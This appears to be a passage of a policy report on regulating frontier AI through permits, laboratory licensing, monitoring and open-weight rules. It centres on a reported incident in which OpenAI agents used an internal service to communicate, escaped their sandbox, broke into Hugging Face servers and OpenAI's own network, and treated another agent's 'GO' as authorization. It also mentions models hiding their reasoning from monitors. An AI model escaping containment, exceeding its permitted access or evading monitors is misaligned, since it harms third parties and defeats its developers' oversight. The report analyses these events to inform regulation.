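The full account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), traces the problem to May. OpenAI trained and tested its models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. The models could still install software through an internal service called Artifactory. During training, some agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) began using this service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May one had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating.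 OpenAI rebuilt the service, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were online again.

In ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, agents had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a software flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents searched for solutions elsewhere, found exposed Hugging Face credentials and used previously unknown flaws to get in. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Most of the agents already had the right answer but believed that OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

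Some agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated to attack an outside company but carried on after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorization. Agents also broke into OpenAI's research network, and the company's security monitoring did not detect them until 19 July.

A permit triggered by public release would not have covered any of this, because OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype and would never have applied. Approval of a finished product would not have helped either. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and these agents copied private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. For the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. It later found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A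 regulator could have examined the version on sale, correctly judged it safe enough, and learned little about what the same model might do in OpenAI's own tests.

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

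### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may also use a model heavily without releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff were using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson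 said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence for their main point. If these models are as hard to control as the sources say, a strict release permit could make things worse by giving a company another reason to keep its strongest model in-house, where fewer outsiders can examine it.

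The company could still make money from such a model by selling software the model writes or drugs it designs, without letting customers use the model itself. A permit law would have to specify whether selling a model's work counts as deploying it. If it doesn't count, developers could avoid the permit much as Bird tried to avoid San Francisco's by renting scooters out by the month.

### What the law says about testing

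The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress goes furthest towards closing this gap, because it includes government tests before internal deployment. But OpenAI's agents misused the company's systems during training, and they broke into Hugging Face during the kind of test that is supposed to come before deployment. Unless the final bill also covers how companies train and test their models, the government's tests could come too late to prevent such incidents.

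Hashim and colleagues report that another part of the draft, which fits the incident better, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could then seek compensation without arguing about whether the model had been "deployed". Liability gives developers a reason to build better sandboxes, but it can't fully compensate the victims of a disaster that costs more than the developer is worth.

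Other federal proposals would mainly help officials find out about incidents like the break-in. No federal agency had advance visibility into it, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The July FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report afterwards, since it covered loss of control even when nobody was hurt. Its rule on models that deceive their developers applied only "outside a designed evaluation", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). That exception makes sense for tests that try to provoke deception in a safe setting, but less sense for a test that has reached somebody else's servers.

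The EU's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer in OpenAI's position could say it was researching a prototype, and the European Commission could reply that the research was no longer confined to a laboratory once the agents entered another company's network. The Commission's reading is attractive, but the Act seems to be written for planned field trials rather than for agents that escape.

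The Act's coverage of in-house use is also uncertain. Its preamble says the duties on general-purpose models do not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect anyone's rights. An internal model that writes most of the code for a public product could reasonably be judged exempt or covered.

### Licensing the laboratory

One remedy would be to require a permit before training any model above a certain size. OpenAI describes its prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a threshold based on computing power would probably have covered it. But the regulator would have to judge a model that does not exist yet. The regulator would also receive a great many applications, since Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions" that it does not intend to release.

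Licensing the laboratory would be more practical than licensing each model in it, and governments already license laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. A developer would have to keep monitors running during training and tests, report escapes, and show that its sandboxes can contain its models. The licence should not require models in the laboratory to have the safeguards that customers' versions have, because a test of a model's hacking ability is supposed to show what it can do without them.

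Monitoring has the best evidence of any condition. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made the estimate. Monitoring may also become less useful if models hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it, which Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes did.

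OpenAI has since required monitoring in all training and testing where models of this capability can use tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A licence could make those rules binding on every large developer, including one tempted to drop them when a rival gets ahead.

Critics can fairly ask who would inspect the laboratories, since CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job, according to Lau and colleagues. But a laboratory licence would involve few companies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July FRONTIER Act, estimates that roughly five developers would have fallen into the Act's top tier. A few dozen good inspectors could cover five companies much more easily than the thousands of businesses that build on their models.

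### Weights that anyone can download

After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It could do this because, as far as anyone knows, it held the only copies. If it had published the weights in June, it could not have deactivated or encrypted the copies on other people's computers.

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues against open-weight models because they can't be recalled after release. Supporters of open models see this as a strength, because no single company can decide who uses the model. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, say that strict rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, so they would benefit from such rules, but that doesn't make Amodei wrong about recall.

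The break-in also gave supporters of open weights a good example. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers without sending the stolen passwords to anyone else. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. A permit for hosted models should require providers to admit defenders to such programmes in advance, so that they don't have to apply for access during an attack.

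Some American start-ups already rely on Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap. According to Lau and colleagues, a new trade group, the Little Tech Association, wrote to the Trump administration in July that a ban on these models would cripple such companies. The administration was reportedly considering a ban at the time. A narrower policy would bar Chinese models only from federal contract work and support American open models as an alternative.

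The narrower ban would be fairly easy to enforce because the government can write it into its contracts. It would not affect a criminal with a downloaded copy or most of the private economy. American open models would reduce dependence on China, but nobody could recall them either.

Regulators could impose duties at several other points between the developer and the user.

| Who has the duty | What the rule could require | Who could get around it |
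|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pass a safety test before publishing the weights | Developers in countries without the rule |
| Website hosting the files | Remove models that failed or skipped the test | People who share copies directly |
| Cloud provider | Identify large customers and refuse to run banned models | Anyone with enough hardware of their own |
| Business offering the model to the public | Get a permit and report incidents, as for a hosted model | Private users and criminals |

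The test before publication is the closest equivalent to France's limit on the speed a scooter can be built to reach. It would have to be stricter than the test for a hosted model, because a skilled user can train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests. Evaluators should therefore remove the safeguards themselves and assess the model without them. Regulators could not correct a mistaken approval later, because they cannot enforce an expiry date or a usage cap on someone who already has the files. Amodei supports mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says that Anthropic does not want a categorical ban on open weights.

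Duties on cloud providers would have the largest practical effect on businesses, because most companies rent the expensive computers that the biggest open-weight models need. Small firms would be hit hardest. Lau and colleagues report that more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, argued in July that restrictions would harm small businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models. Several of these companies had a commercial interest in the matter, since they sell chips or computing power to users of open models, but a start-up that had to rebuild its product would still face a cost.

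### Developers and users abroad

A government with a large market can make foreign developers follow its rules by threatening to keep them out. The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere that offer their models in Europe, and a general-purpose developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there. The threat works best on a company that wants European customers and has something to lose.

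A company can also decide that the market isn't worth the trouble. In 2024 Meta held back its new image-reading models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and its licence excluded people and companies based there. Europeans could still find the files through other sites. The threat of losing market access is even weaker against a developer that gives its weights away, because it may have no European sales to lose.

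Capabilities can also leave a country through ordinary use of a hosted model. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of training cheaper models on huge numbers of Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) adds that critics regard distillation as a standard part of AI development. A permit could help here by capping each customer's use, which would make collecting millions of answers slower. A copier could open thousands of accounts to get around the cap, but the developer could then look for that pattern.

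Cloud providers could also watch for dangerous training. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American providers verify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Such a rule could catch a foreign developer that rents American computers, but would miss one that owns a data centre in its own country. Export controls on chips make such a data centre more expensive, though smuggling reduces their effect.

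The remaining option is agreements between governments. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the United States to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to pause development, but did not ask for a pause. Governments mostly lack that ability today because no country can easily check what another is training.

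An agreement could be useful without covering everything. The United States and China could agree to warn each other when a model escapes a test, and to test the strongest models before anyone publishes their weights. Both have power grids and hospitals that an escaped model could damage, so each has a reason to agree even if it does not trust the other. Verification would be easier for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide, than for model files that fit on a few hard drives. The main difficulty is that a treaty can take years to negotiate, while these models improve within months.

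### Whether strict permits push people outside

Opponents of permits argue that strict rules drive people to products the rules don't cover. Suppose that each year criminals try to misuse a hosted model 1,000 times and succeed 100 times. A permit forces the developer to improve its safeguards, which cuts successes to 50 per 1,000 attempts. On an open-weight model with no safeguards, 400 per 1,000 would succeed. If a share *s* of the attempts moves to the open model, the number of successes becomes:

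50 × (1 − *s*) + 400 × *s* = 50 + 350*s*

This reaches the original 100 when *s* is one seventh, so the permit would make things worse if more than about 14% of the attempts moved. That threshold seems easy to exceed, since determined criminals are presumably the most willing to move, and some law-abiding start-ups already use Chinese models to save money.

The usual reply is that the most capable models are still few, expensive and hosted by their developers. This is convincing for crimes that need an ability only the newest models have, but not for scams and other crimes that older models already handle well. About five companies have the money to be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and a criminal who leaves them has to accept a weaker model. If the crime needs the newest models, its success rate on the open model would be close to zero instead of 400 in 1,000, so every criminal who moved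 would be one fewer to worry about.

The advantage is also temporary. In August OpenAI warned that many other models, including open ones, would soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. If open models reach a dangerous ability eight months after the first hosted model, a permit that keeps criminals from using the hosted model delays their access to that ability by at most eight months. Software maintainers could repair a lot in that time, but only if they get access to the model early and have the staff to fix the flaws it finds.
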